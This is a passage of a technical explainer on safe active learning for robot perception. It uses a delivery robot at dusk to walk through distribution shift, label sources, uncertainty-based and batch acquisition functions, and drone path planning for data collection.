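# Safe active learning for perception: how an autonomous system can gather training data during operation without unacceptable risk

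## The problem: a perception module that must learn while it is in use

Safe active learning for perception is the study of how a robot, vehicle or drone can gather training data for its own perception module while it works, without unacceptable risk to people or to itself. The perception module is a learned model that turns sensor readings into estimates of the system's own state and its surroundings. Engineers train it on a fixed dataset before release. Conditions in use then differ from those in the dataset, the estimates get worse, and data from the new conditions would help improve them. The learning is active because the system itself chooses which data to gather or have labelled. This is hard to do safely because the useful data often lie close to the people and obstacles that the module perceives badly, and because an update can make the module worse.

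### A delivery robot at dusk

Suppose a small robot carries parcels along city pavements. It has one camera, and its perception module estimates the distance to each pedestrian in view. Its makers trained the module on daylight images, but the days are getting shorter and the evening round now runs into dusk.

Real designs look much like this. *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot-Pedestrians Interactions* (Tushe and Farooq, 2025) describes a pipeline for delivery robots that uses a single camera. One network detects pedestrians, other components track them between frames and estimate their posture, and a model called Depth Anything estimates depth at every pixel. Tushe and Farooq left out stereo cameras and lidar (ranging by laser) because of the computing and power these need on a light robot, but they acknowledge that flat images don't give reliable distances, especially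 in poor light. They tested the pipeline on recorded street video.

The perception module feeds a planner, which picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into wheel commands. Both depend on the module's estimate for information about the pedestrian. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) models such a robot at 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s. Suppose that half a second passes between image and braking, and that the brakes then slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. The robot covers about 0.7 m before braking and just under 1 m while braking, for a total of about 1.7 m. If the planner orders a stop at an estimated distance of 2.5 m, and the estimate is correct, the robot stops about 0.8 m from a standing pedestrian. If the module overestimates the distance by half, the pedestrian is only 1.67 m away when the planner orders the stop, which leaves no margin. Underestimates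 are less serious because they only make the robot stop too early and too often, but such stops can still cause problems. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes abrupt stops and near-collisions among hurried pedestrians looking at their phones in a business district.

An error of that size is quite possible. *DepthDark* (2025) reports results on night-time street images for Depth Anything V2, a newer version of the model in Tushe and Farooq's pipeline. The model's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 51.8% of pixels, and within a factor of about 1.56 for 84.3%. So roughly one pixel in six is off by more than the robot's whole margin, in either direction. Those images were taken from a car and cover distances up to 60 m, so they are a poor guide to the exact error at two metres.

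The cleanest comparison for dusk comes from simulation, where light can change while everything else stays the same. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) trained models on clear daytime scenes from a driving simulator and tested them under other conditions. The depth error, on a logarithmic scale, was 9.6 by day, 19.7 at dawn or dusk and 27.9 at night. It changed little from its daytime value under overcast skies (8.9) or in rain (10.3). Average precision for a detector of road users and other objects fell from 46.9% by day to 37.3% at dawn or dusk and 15.4% at night.

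In tests on real images, training on the right data helped modestly. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors trained on daytime images with the same detectors trained on real night images, and tested both versions at night. Training on night images lowered the miss rate from 20.0% to 14.0% for one detector and from 19.0% to 16.0% for the other.

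### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its data in operation. Here *x* is the camera image, *y* is the true distance, and *p* and *q* denote probabilities in training and in operation. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, *p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)*, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

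In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, *p(x) ≠ q(x)*, but the relation from input to answer, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. Dusk is the standard example. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) uses almost the same one, a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Fewer photons reach the sensor, the camera raises its gain and amplifies the noise, longer exposures blur moving objects, and street lamps flare. The module has to estimate distances from images unlike any in its training data.

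Label shift is the reverse: the answers change in frequency, *p(y) ≠ q(y)*, but the images that go with a given answer do not, which *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) writes as an unchanged *p(x | y)*. The robot meets this in the evening crowd outside a railway station. A person one metre away looks the same as in training, but people at that distance are now far more common. A module trained mostly on people at five metres will tend to overestimate the distance when an image is ambiguous, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

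Concept shift changes the relation itself: the same image now goes with a different distance. Suppose that a knock bends the camera bracket. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into street images at altered sizes and positions and watched the output of one depth network, MonoDepth. Changing a car's size alone left the estimated distance where it was. Changing its vertical position moved the estimate, much as in the formula

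*Z = f Y / y′*

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *Y* the camera's height above flat ground, and *y′* the number of pixels between the image centre and the point where the object meets the ground. (They write plain *y* for the last quantity, a letter already in use here for the true distance.)

If the robot's camera is half a metre above the ground and has a focal length of 500 pixels, the feet of a pedestrian 5 m away appear 50 pixels below the centre of the image. If the knock tips the camera down by two degrees, everything in the image moves up by about 17.5 pixels, so the feet appear 32.5 pixels below the centre and the formula gives a distance of 7.7 m. MonoDepth did better than the formula because it detected part of the tilt from the image. In the test with shifted crops, its depth maps reflected about 71% of the true shift in the horizon. If the other 29%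 went uncorrected, the estimate for this pedestrian would be 5.6 m. This result comes from one network tested on images taken from a car, and van Dijk and de Croon left open whether other networks behave the same way.

The three kinds of shift overlap in practice. Dusk and the evening crowd arrive together. A tilted camera also changes the images slightly, so a module that can locate the horizon in them could treat the tilt as covariate shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where operating inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs, the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined and cannot be estimated. Daylight data contain no dusk images, so a person or another source must supply true distances at dusk to determine whether a given dusk image still corresponds to the same distance.

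### Where the labels come from

A label is the correct answer for one input, here the true distance to the pedestrian in one image. The robot collects thousands of dusk images just by driving, but none of them are labeled.

A human annotator can supply some of what is missing, such as a box round a pedestrian the module overlooked, but can hardly judge distance from a flat image to within a few centimetres. Human annotation is also slow and expensive. Sun and colleagues note that labelling costs often restrict the annotations in real driving datasets to selected frames, and George and colleagues call collecting and annotating representative night scenes costly and hard to scale.

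A second sensor is a more natural source of distance labels. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026), a study of depth estimation from radar and camera, evaluates its method against lidar on 5,282 daytime and 587 night-time frames, and the same lidar readings could serve as training labels. Lidar emits its own light, so it still works at dusk. Researchers have also trained single-camera depth networks on stereo pairs since 2016. An operator who cannot afford lidar on every robot might fit it to a few and retrain the whole fleet on the data they collect.

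A later, closer view can serve a similar purpose without extra hardware. For the camera above, a constant error of 5 pixels in the position of the feet would shift the distance estimate by about 11% at 5 m but only 2% at 1 m. The robot can therefore take the estimate from close up, add the distance its wheels have covered since the earlier image, and attach the sum to that image as its label. This works for a stationary object such as a bollard, but a pedestrian's movement between the two views introduces error into the label. The close estimate also comes from the same module, so any fault that persists at short range will affect the label too.

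The physical outcome of an action can also supply a label. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) reviews robots that push and pull objects to find their mass and friction, which no camera shows directly. For the delivery robot, contact gives an unambiguous label, since a pressed bumper means a distance of zero, but contact with a pedestrian is what the robot must avoid. An outcome without contact gives less information. If a robot 0.54 m wide passes between two bins without touching either, it learns that the gap was at least 0.54 m wide, but not how much wider.

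### Two choices and two risks

A mobile robot that uses active learning has two choices to make. The first is which of the data it encounters to keep. At ten frames a second, the camera produces 36,000 images in an hour of dusk, and Sinha and colleagues point out that robot fleets cannot store or label everything they record. They also argue that saving recordings only when the whole system fails is not enough, because such failures have to be rare, while errors in the system's learned parts are frequent. The robot therefore needs a rule for ranking images, known in machine learning as an acquisition function.

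The other choice is where to go for new data. The robot could take the darker of two streets, or slow down near a bus stop to record people at close range. Keeping or discarding an image adds no physical danger to a trip the robot would have made anyway, but choosing the darker street does, because it changes where the robot goes.

Besides the risk of harm while gathering data, there is a risk of harm afterwards, from a model that the update has made worse. This second risk remains however cautiously the data was collected. Sun and colleagues measured it on models that label each pixel of a street scene (road, person, car), scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. They adapted a daytime model to new conditions without labels. For night, the score rose from 42.8% to 45.3%, and to 47.3% when the adaptation went through intermediate stages of darkness. For fog, the same two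 procedures lowered the score from 62.4% to 59.1% and 57.3%. In a further test, the model updated itself frame by frame as day turned to night and back to day. It improved at night but lost accuracy on daytime scenes, and did not regain it when daylight returned. The delivery robot's module could likewise adapt to dusk on Tuesday and then misjudge pedestrians on Wednesday morning.

Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. A robot that keeps far from people after sunset collects almost no dusk images of people at one or two metres, where errors are most dangerous, so the updated module must extrapolate at those distances. The robot also uses the module being updated to judge how close it may go, so a fault in the module can hide the danger of collecting the data that would correct it.

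### Three timescales

Sinha and colleagues sort the difficulties of unfamiliar data by timescale, and each of their three scales gives the delivery robot a different problem.

The shortest timescale is a single decision. The robot has one image taken at dusk and a fraction of a second to act, which is too little time for retraining to help. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the perception module can be trusted, can help when combined with a fallback such as stopping. The monitor should take into account the consequences of errors as well as the errors themselves. In one drone example, overlooking a distant bird matters far less than overlooking a nearby tree.

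The next case is the episode, which for the robot is one delivery round. Nearly all the images from this trip are dark, so they are not independent draws from a large mixture of conditions. Suppose that the module misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and that a collision takes five misses in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five frames of a given run is 1 in 100,000. If instead one person in ten is wearing a dark coat and stays invisible to the module throughout, the chance is 1 in 10. The average error rate is the same in both cases. During an episode, the robot can also change which conditions it encounters, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that it steer away from those where it has little data. This is sound advice for a single trip, but it hinders learning because those are the conditions worth recording.

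The longest timescale is the cycle of deployment, retraining and redeployment, which takes weeks or months. Engineers traditionally oversee data selection and labelling at this scale. Active learning during operation moves data gathering, and sometimes the model update, into the episode, where there is less time for checks.

### Neighbouring problems

Offline retraining is the obvious alternative. The operator sends out a supervised test robot at dusk, labels the recordings, then trains, tests and ships a new module. Between releases, every robot runs a fixed module. Some of the training data can be synthetic. George and colleagues turned labelled daytime images into artificial night images and cut one detector's night-time miss rate from 20.0% to 16.0% without any labelled night data. Adding some real night images reduced it to 14.0%, which matched training on the full real set. When a shift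 is foreseeable, as nightfall is, there is a strong case for retraining offline instead of having the robot learn during use. The case is weaker for changes nobody thought to simulate, such as a bent bracket or an unfamiliar kind of street lamp.

Active perception also involves movement, but for a different purpose. Li and colleagues define it as acting partly to obtain an observation that the system then uses in a later estimate or decision. A robot that edges sideways to see past a parked van is doing active perception, while one that receives new images as it follows its route is not. The sideways move leaves the robot's perception module unchanged. Active learning, by their definition, selects samples for labelling or training. Choosing where to go for new data has elements of both, because the robot moves to obtain an observation but benefits later, through a changed model.

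Finally, safe reinforcement learning tries to improve a policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, by trial and error without dangerous trials. In the delivery robot, the planner and controller stay as they are and only the distance estimate changes. (A robot trained end to end, from image to motor command, has no such division, so the two problems merge.) Tools from safe reinforcement learning therefore carry over only in part. Sinha and colleagues mention safety filters, which override a learned policy's commands when these would lead to danger, and note that many of them apply where the system's dynamics and state are known. But for the robot at dusk, the distance to the pedestrian, which is part of that state, is uncertain.

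## Choosing which observations to keep and label

Suppose the delivery robot keeps to its planned route and its operator can afford to label one image in a hundred. Of the 36,000 images from an hour of dusk, the robot may keep 360. Most of the rest show empty pavement or the same pedestrian, recorded ten times a second. To choose which images to keep, the robot needs an acquisition function that gives high scores to those from which the perception module would learn most. Nearly all common acquisition functions start from the module's uncertainty.

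### Uncertainty that a label can remove

Take a detector that reports the probability *p* that a certain patch of the image contains a pedestrian. Its predictive entropy, in bits, is

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

which is 0 when the detector is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. An obvious rule is to label the images with the highest entropy, but this wastes labels. Train four detectors separately (an ensemble) and run them on two frames. On frame A, all four give a probability of 0.5. On frame B, two give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both frames, so both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit.

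Frame A might show a shape behind frosted glass that is a person half the time and a poster the other half. If all four detectors have learned this, one more labelled example will hardly change them. On frame B, two detectors are badly wrong, and the label settles which two. The mutual information between the label and the model's parameters separates the two cases. For *K* detectors with probabilities *pₖ* and average *p̄*, it is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

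*I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)*

The mutual information for frame A is 1 − 1 = 0. For frame B, each detector on its own has an entropy of 0.29 bit, so the mutual information is about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bit. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, so only frame B is worth labeling.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) derives this criterion from the aim of learning as much as possible about the parameters *θ*. Computing directly how much each candidate's label would reduce the entropy of *θ* requires updating the model for every candidate and every possible label, and the entropy of a large set of parameters is hard to compute. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same quantity equals *H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]*, where *D* is the data so far. This version needs only the model's output probabilities,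 and the ensemble formula above approximates it by averaging over *K* models. The paper calls the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It also explains when plain entropy is good enough. If the noise is the same for every input, the second term is constant and does not affect the ranking. In classification the noise varies, so a learner that ranks candidates by entropy alone can keep selecting ambiguous points like frame A.

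For distance estimates, variance can replace entropy. If model *k* predicts a distance *μₖ* with noise variance *σₖ²*, the total variance is the average of the *σₖ²* plus the variance of the *μₖ* about their mean. The second part is the disagreement between models, which is the part worth labeling data to reduce.

The practical gain depends on details that the formulas don't specify. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) tested several scores at NVIDIA in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. They trained six detectors on 100,000 road images, scored the rest of a set of 847,000, added the 200,000 highest-scoring images and retrained. Each image has thousands of positions where an object might be, so they had to combine many scores into one. Taking the maximum worked better than the average for both entropy and mutual information. Mutual information gave a precision of 75.3, against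 73.4 for random selection. Plain entropy reached 75.2, so the distinction between frames A and B made almost no difference to accuracy. The images chosen by mutual information contained 4.77 million objects to label, those chosen by entropy 5.30 million and the random ones 3.70 million. For an operator who pays by the box, labeling the images chosen by mutual information would therefore cost 29% more than labeling the random ones. A substitute for the ensemble that takes less compute, running one network several times with random units switched off, reached 72.0, which is below random selection.

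### Avoiding near-duplicates

Retraining after every label is impractical, so the robot has to choose images in batches. If it picks only the highest-scoring images, it may fill a batch with consecutive frames of the same hard-to-classify pedestrian.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, solve this by scoring the batch as a whole:

*I(y₁, …, y_b ; θ) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − E_θ Σᵢ H(yᵢ | θ)*

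The first term is now the entropy of all the labels together. If frame B′ is a near-copy of B and the four detectors give the same probabilities on both, adding the separate scores gives 1.43 bits for the pair, but the joint score is only 0.88 bit. Once B has a label, the label of B′ adds just 0.17 bit. A frame C splits the detectors differently if the first and third give 0.95, rather than the first and second as on B. B and C have a joint score of the full 1.43 bits, because their two labels together can single out one of the four detectors.

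Kirsch and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. When they added three slightly noisy copies of every image to the pool, choosing the images with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while choosing by joint score kept its advantage. On the ordinary digit set, with batches of ten, choosing by joint score took a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 for individual scores.

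Finding the best batch would mean comparing every subset of the pool. Kirsch and colleagues instead add one image at a time, always the one that raises the joint score most, and prove that the result reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the best achievable score. The number of label combinations still grows exponentially with batch size, so they switched to random sampling of combinations after about four images. To reduce this computation, *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation.

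A simpler way to choose diverse images is to measure how far apart they are. A network turns each image into a vector of features, and the learner repeatedly picks the image *x* with the largest value of *s(x) · d(x)*, where *s* is its uncertainty and *d* is the distance from *x* to the nearest image already chosen. Haussmann and colleagues tested this method and a randomised variant with batches of 10,000 images. The randomised version scored 71.2, compared with 70.4 for choosing the highest uncertainties alone and 69.7 for random selection. With features from a different network, the same method scored 70.2, slightly below uncertainty alone. The measured distance between two images depends on the features, and a network trained on daytime images may not produce good features for images taken at dusk.

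### Deciding as the images arrive

A robot receives images as a stream, but all of the above assumes a pool that the learner can search at leisure. The robot doesn't know whether a better image is coming, and storage, bandwidth and labelers' patience limit what it can keep.

In the *FrameScope* experiments (Zhu and Yoon, 2025), a vehicle encounters 6,000 frames between updates. Sending all of them to a server takes 15.5 GB, while selecting 600 on board and sending only those takes 1.5 GB. At the same image size, the delivery robot's hour of footage at dusk would come to about 93 GB.

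Some decisions can wait a little. A robot with room for 600 images can hold the best so far and drop the worst whenever a better one arrives. Others can't, above all questions to a person who is standing there now. Saran, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, treat this strict case, in which the learner sees each item once and must decide at once. For each image they compute a vector *g*, the change that training would make to the network's last layer if its own best guess were the correct label. When the network is confident, *g* is small. The probability of requesting a label is

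*p = q · gᵀS⁻¹g / tr(S⁻¹A)*

(capped at 1), where *q* is the share of images the operator wants labelled, *S* is the sum of *ggᵀ* over the images already chosen, and *A* is the average of *ggᵀ* over all images so far. The numerator is large when the network's prediction is uncertain and *g* points in a direction that earlier choices have not covered. The denominator estimates the average of the numerator, which keeps the share of images chosen near *q*.

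Suppose half the images would push the weights in one direction and half would push them equally hard at right angles to it, and the robot has kept nine of the first kind and one of the second. With *q* at 1%, the next image of the first kind has a 0.2% chance of being selected, and the next of the second kind has a 1.8% chance. Saran and colleagues found that replacing this denominator with a fixed scaling factor could badly overshoot or undershoot the budget, and often used most of it early in the stream. In that case, the robot would use up its labels before it was properly dark.

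Simple rules also do badly when change is gradual. Zhu and Yoon trained a small detector on one driving dataset, then updated it in six phases on another, using labels from a larger detector. One rule chose frames in which objects appeared or disappeared, and another chose frames with many objects. When the phases differed by time of day, both rules scored lower than random selection, with precisions of 0.469 and 0.434 against 0.472. (Zhu and Yoon's text gives 0.479 for the first rule, which would put it just above random selection.) They suggest that slowly changing light doesn't trigger a rule that depends on events. Their own method reached 0.494, and labelling every frame gave about 0.552.

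That method estimates how much a frame would contribute to training from a window of five frames. It gives more weight to fast-changing scenes, such as a white minivan passing a stationary car, on the grounds that they are rarer and less repetitive. But in the published formula the same weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Unless the code differs from the formula, the experiments don't test whether favouring fast scenes helps.

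### Labels for a satellite camera

Spacecraft face all these limits in severe form. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) lists scarce storage, short and narrow radio links, expensive human labels and little computing power for retraining. It adds that trusted systems often need updates in separate, tested versions, which rules out learning from each image as it arrives.

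One design first measures how uncertain the model is about each image in a batch, then picks a diverse subset. The uncertainty measure works on a single trained network. It estimates how much each weight could change without making the network fit the training data poorly, and how much those changes would affect the output for the new image. If the output would change a lot, the training data do not support the prediction.

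In the second step, each image *i* gets a matrix *Lᵢ* that represents how its label would update the model. An algorithm then looks for weights *cᵢ*, most of them zero, that make the weighted sum of the *Lᵢ* as close as possible to the unweighted sum over the whole batch. If two images would update the model in the same way, the algorithm can keep one and double its weight. An image with a lens flare and one with the Earth in the background would change different parts of the model, so the algorithm tends to keep both.

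The test task was to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from simulated camera images. Banerjee and colleagues first trained the network on 300 images with empty space behind the satellite. They then gave it 100 batches of 20 images. Some of these images had the Earth behind the satellite or a lens flare, and a growing share of pixels (up to 10%) failed. After each batch, the network trained on the images the selection method had chosen. They measured performance on a scale from 0% (no labels) to 100% (all images labeled), and tried labeling budgets from 5% to 75% of the images.

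Random selection helped. Choosing the most uncertain images did better on average, and choosing a diverse subset did best, with results comparable to labelling everything but with half the labels. When the labelling budget was generous, the diverse selection method left part of it unused and never went above 60%. On images with empty space behind the satellite, no method made much difference because the network had little left to learn.

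The test conditions were more favorable than in real operation because correct labels were available immediately after each batch. A real spacecraft would have to keep using the old model while it waited for labels, a delay that Banerjee and colleagues identify as future work.

### A robot that asks people

A robot on the ground may have someone nearby who can identify an object for it. Lee, Birr and colleagues (2025) built *CLEVER*, a system that asks for help when it is unsure what an object is, learns from the reply within a minute and carries on. They believe it is the first active learner to use deep networks on a stream of images on a physical robot.

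Large pretrained networks, whose weights stay fixed, outline each object in view and describe it with a feature vector. A separate small classifier for each kind of object uses these features to estimate the probability that the object is of that kind. Each classifier has a probability distribution over its weights rather than fixed values, and starts from what it learned on synthetic images or in an earlier round. When the entropy of the prediction exceeds a threshold, the robot asks a person, who names the object and shows it from several sides. From a random subset of the resulting images, the system picks the most informative ones using the joint score of Kirsch and colleagues, then retrains only the classifier for that kind of object.

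Thirteen people each brought an object they had chosen, including transparent, jointed and soft ones. Each time the system queried a user, the user supplied 80 images, and the system trained on 32 of them. It needed an average of 2.0 rounds of queries to recognise an object with more than 85% confidence, and training took about 18 seconds. It queried the user when it should have in 91.2% of cases, though with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between users. In a separate comparison on recorded images, the full system needed an average of 1.5 queries to reach 85% precision, while a version without the probability distributions needed 4.3. Lee and colleagues also ran the system on a humanoid robot, ARMAR-6, with an apple, a banana and a T-shirt.

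The results are encouraging for household objects, but two features of the design would worry the operator of a delivery robot. The users' sessions ended when the system was confident, even though it could still be wrong. The system can also steady its predictions by adding the log-odds from successive frames, which treats each frame as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, five frames that each give a probability of 0.7 combine to 0.986, and the entropy falls from 0.88 bit to 0.11. If the five frames are nearly identical, the later ones add almost no information, but the robot may still become confident enough to stop requesting a label.

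### Confident errors

Every score so far depends on uncertainty in the detectors' outputs. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat walks past at dusk and all four detectors give a probability of 0.02 that a person is present. The predictive entropy is 0.14 bit and the mutual information is zero, so the frame ranks far below frame B and the robot discards it, along with the next hundred frames of the same person. The module misses the pedestrian in every frame, and it will keep making this error because none of the frames is labelled.

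In active learning theory, skipping frames on which all candidate classifiers agree is sound as long as the correct classifier is among them. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes algorithms that request a label only where at least two candidates disagree. It explains that where all of them agree, the shared answer must be correct, so a label would add nothing. But four detectors trained on the same daylight images may all make the same mistakes on unfamiliar scenes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers on unfamiliar data. Lee and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when their system, trained on an apple, had trouble producing reliable uncertainty estimates for a red pear. Small shifts from the training data may be worse than large ones, because a classifier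 can more easily confuse a pear with an apple than a T-shirt with anything it knows.

One alternative is to look for unfamiliar images instead of uncertain predictions. The measure that Banerjee and colleagues use partly does this, because it assesses whether the training data support a prediction as well as how certain the prediction is. But it still relies on the network's internal response to the image, so if the network responds to a dark coat just as it does to a dark wall, the image will be scored as familiar.

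The robot can also choose some of the frames to label at random. Suppose it uses 36 of its 360 labels each hour this way. If people the module cannot detect appear in 5% of frames, the chance of labeling at least one such frame in an hour is 84%. If they appear in one frame in a thousand, the robot will label one every 28 hours on average. Random sampling therefore finds common blind spots much faster than rare ones. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the module's error rate, unlike choosing frames for their difficulty.

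A result from Haussmann and colleagues gives a rough indication of how much precision is lost by reserving part of the labeling budget for random images. Selecting only the images about which the detectors were most confident gave a precision of 68.0, far below random selection. Splitting the budget evenly between the most and the least confident images gave 74.0, which was still above random selection but 1.3 points below selecting only the images with the highest mutual information. Reserving a tenth of the budget for random images should reduce precision by less than 1.3 points.

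### Errors that change what the robot does

A frame can also be informative without mattering much to the decisions the model will serve. Houlsby and colleagues say their criterion does not take those decisions into account. They see this as an advantage when nobody knows how the model will later be used, and note that choosing labels to reduce the expected loss from decisions usually takes a lot of computation. For the delivery robot, however, the use is known. Sinha and colleagues call for measures of uncertainty that reflect the performance of the whole system.

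The planner from the dusk example orders a stop when the estimated distance is 2.5 m or less. Four models place a pedestrian at 12, 14, 18 and 20 m on one frame, and at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 m on another. The standard deviation is 3.2 m on the first frame and 0.22 m on the second, so a score based on variance ranks the first much higher. But the robot would keep driving under all four estimates on the first frame, while on the second, only two of the four would make it stop. A score based on the entropy of the planner's action gives the first frame 0 bits and the second 1 bit. An operator can also multiply this score by the severity of a mistake, so that overestimates of short distances count for more than needless stops.

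*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) aims for the best planning performance within a given labelling budget. It applies to networks trained end to end, from images to a driving plan, so planning performance is already the training objective. When perception is a separate module, someone has to decide how errors in distance translate into harm.

Weighting by consequence does not catch confident errors, because the weights come from the same estimates. If all four models place a pedestrian at 12 m who is really at 2 m, they all lead the planner to the same action and the frame scores zero. A short buffer of recent images can expose some of these errors. If the module places a bollard at 8 m, and then at 2 m after the robot has driven 3 m towards it, the first estimate should have been about 5 m, and the robot can keep the earlier image however confident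 the module was. A walking pedestrian could cover the missing 3 m in the two seconds between the images, so for people a mismatch of this size is weak evidence of an error. A pedestrian who suddenly appears in the output at close range on an open pavement is better evidence, and a good reason to keep the preceding frames. Neither rule catches a person in a dark coat whom the module fails to detect at every distance. Finding that person takes a random sample or a second sensor.

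## Moving to where the module is weak

A delivery robot that keeps to its route can choose only among the images the route provides. If the module is weak in unlit side streets and the route has none, no acquisition function can select images of them, so the robot has to change its path. Julius Rückin, Marija Popović and colleagues have worked out how to do this for drones that photograph the ground. They use a form of informative path planning, which means choosing a path by how valuable the measurements along it will be, within a limit on time or energy.

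### From uncertain pixels to a flight path

The drone's network assigns each pixel of an aerial image to a class such as building, vegetation or car. In the first version of the method (Rückin, Jin and colleagues, 2022, *Informative Path Planning for Active Learning in Aerial Semantic Mapping*), the drone starts by estimating how uncertain the network is at each pixel. To do this, it runs the network many times on the same image, with different random units switched off each time, and computes the mutual information between the pixel's label and the network's weights. The benefit of more runs levels off at about 20 per image.

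The drone then transfers these values to a grid map. Its position is known and its camera points straight down, so each pixel corresponds to a patch of ground. Each cell of the map holds the average uncertainty of all images that have covered it and the number of those images.

Next, the planner scores possible camera positions:

*score(x) = U(x) / (N(x) · c(x))*

where *U(x)* is the total uncertainty of the ground visible from position *x*, *N(x)* is the total count for the same ground, and *c(x)* is the flight time to get there. Suppose the ground under position A has an average uncertainty of 0.3 per cell, that one earlier image has covered it, and that A is 10 seconds away. Its score is 0.03. Position B has an uncertainty of 0.5 and the same count but is 25 seconds away, so it scores 0.02 and the drone flies to A. If two earlier images had covered A, its score would be 0.015 and B would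 win.

The best planner in this study looks five positions ahead. It can predict how the counts will rise with each planned image, which steers later positions towards other ground, but not how the uncertainty will change, because that depends on images the drone hasn't taken. An optimiser then adjusts the five positions, and the drone flies to the first, takes a picture and plans again. It repeats this until its 1,800 seconds of flight time run out.

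After the mission, people label the images pixel by pixel and the network trains on everything collected so far, starting each time from its original pretrained state. The map is now out of date because it shows where the old network was weak. Rückin, Magistri and colleagues (2023), in *An Informative Path Planning Framework for Active Learning in UAV-based Semantic Mapping*, therefore run the retrained network on all the stored images and rebuild the map before the next flight. They also show that the planner can use other measures of uncertainty, either disagreement within an ensemble or how much a new image differs from the training images.

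### How many labels the detours save

The usual alternative is a coverage path, which sweeps back and forth over the area. Rückin and colleagues compared the two in 2022 in simulated missions using images cut from an aerial mosaic of Potsdam. The planner that looks ahead reached an overlap score of about 57% with roughly 250 labelled images. A simpler planner, which heads for the most uncertain edge of the current image, needed about 520 for the same score. Both did better than coverage paths, while a planner that flies to the most uncertain boundary of the explored area only matched the coverage paths.

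Two years later, the ranking of the simple planners reversed. In *Active Learning of Robot Vision Using Adaptive Path Planning* (Rückin, Magistri and colleagues, 2024), the boundary planner needed about 200 images to match what coverage paths achieved with about 600, and the planner that follows image edges was on average no better than coverage. The later experiments averaged over three starting positions instead of using one, and the score was now divided by how often the ground appeared in training images rather than how often the camera had passed over it. Either change could explain the reversal. The planner that looks ahead beat coverage both times, so the evidence for it is firmer.

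Some of the saving may come from avoiding repeat images rather than from finding the network's weak spots. Each image covers 60 by 60 metres and the training area is 900 by 900 metres, so 225 images laid edge to edge would cover all of it. A coverage baseline with 600 images must photograph much of the ground more than once, and any planner that avoids repeats would need fewer labels. Rückin and colleagues tested coverage on three sites in 2023. It was the best baseline in Potsdam, but a random walk beat it on a land-cover mosaic with large uniform areas and in a simulated industrial site, so a random walk is the fairer comparison at those two.

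### Labelling fewer pixels

Labelling every pixel of 200 images is still a lot of work. *Semi-Supervised Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation in Unknown Environments* (Rückin, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) reduces the labelling to 1,000 pixels per image, about 0.6% of the total, and takes further labels from the drone's own map.

To choose pixels for human labelling, the method looks for those whose immediate neighbours the network has assigned to many different classes, since many classes in a small area usually indicate a mistake. It draws the 1,000 pixels at random from the top 5% by this measure. Taking the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels instead worked much worse at first. After three missions, the overlap score for cars was still zero, compared with 47% for the random draw.

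The map provides pseudo-labels, or labels taken from the model's own predictions. Several images usually cover the same spot, and the map combines their predictions. After a mission, the software looks up the map's class for the pixels in further images and keeps 1,000 pixels per image, again chosen at random, from the 5% with the lowest uncertainty.

With human labels on 0.6% of pixels, the network reached a score of about 52.5%, roughly what coverage paths achieved with every pixel labelled. Pseudo-labels raised it to about 56%, and labelling every pixel along the adaptive path gave about 57.5%. Most of the saving therefore comes from choosing the right pixels for people to label, and pseudo-labels close much of the remaining gap to full labelling. The saving in working time is probably smaller than the saving in pixels, because someone still has to look at and interpret each image. Rückin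 and colleagues consider the labelling requests too demanding for an operator to answer repeatedly.

Pseudo-labels cannot fully replace human labelling here. In a comparison where the network started with 16 or 32 fully labelled images from the area, training on the map's labels alone stopped helping after five missions. If the network consistently mistakes one surface for another, the map records the mistake with low uncertainty. This is the same kind of confident error as in the dark-coat example, but here the next round of training reinforces it.

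### A closer view as the teacher

Movement can provide better pseudo-labels when it lets the system see the same object under easier conditions. Closer views can supply labels for distance, and *Mobility Helps Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to recognising objects. A network may mistake a distant motorcycle for a bicycle, then identify it correctly at ten metres. If a tracker links the two views, the later prediction can correct the earlier one.

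The method has to decide how far to trust each view. It groups views by the entropy of the network's prediction, then measures how far the class scores in each group lie from the average of the other views of the same object. A group that scatters widely gets a large variance *σ²* and a small weight. The combined scores for an object are

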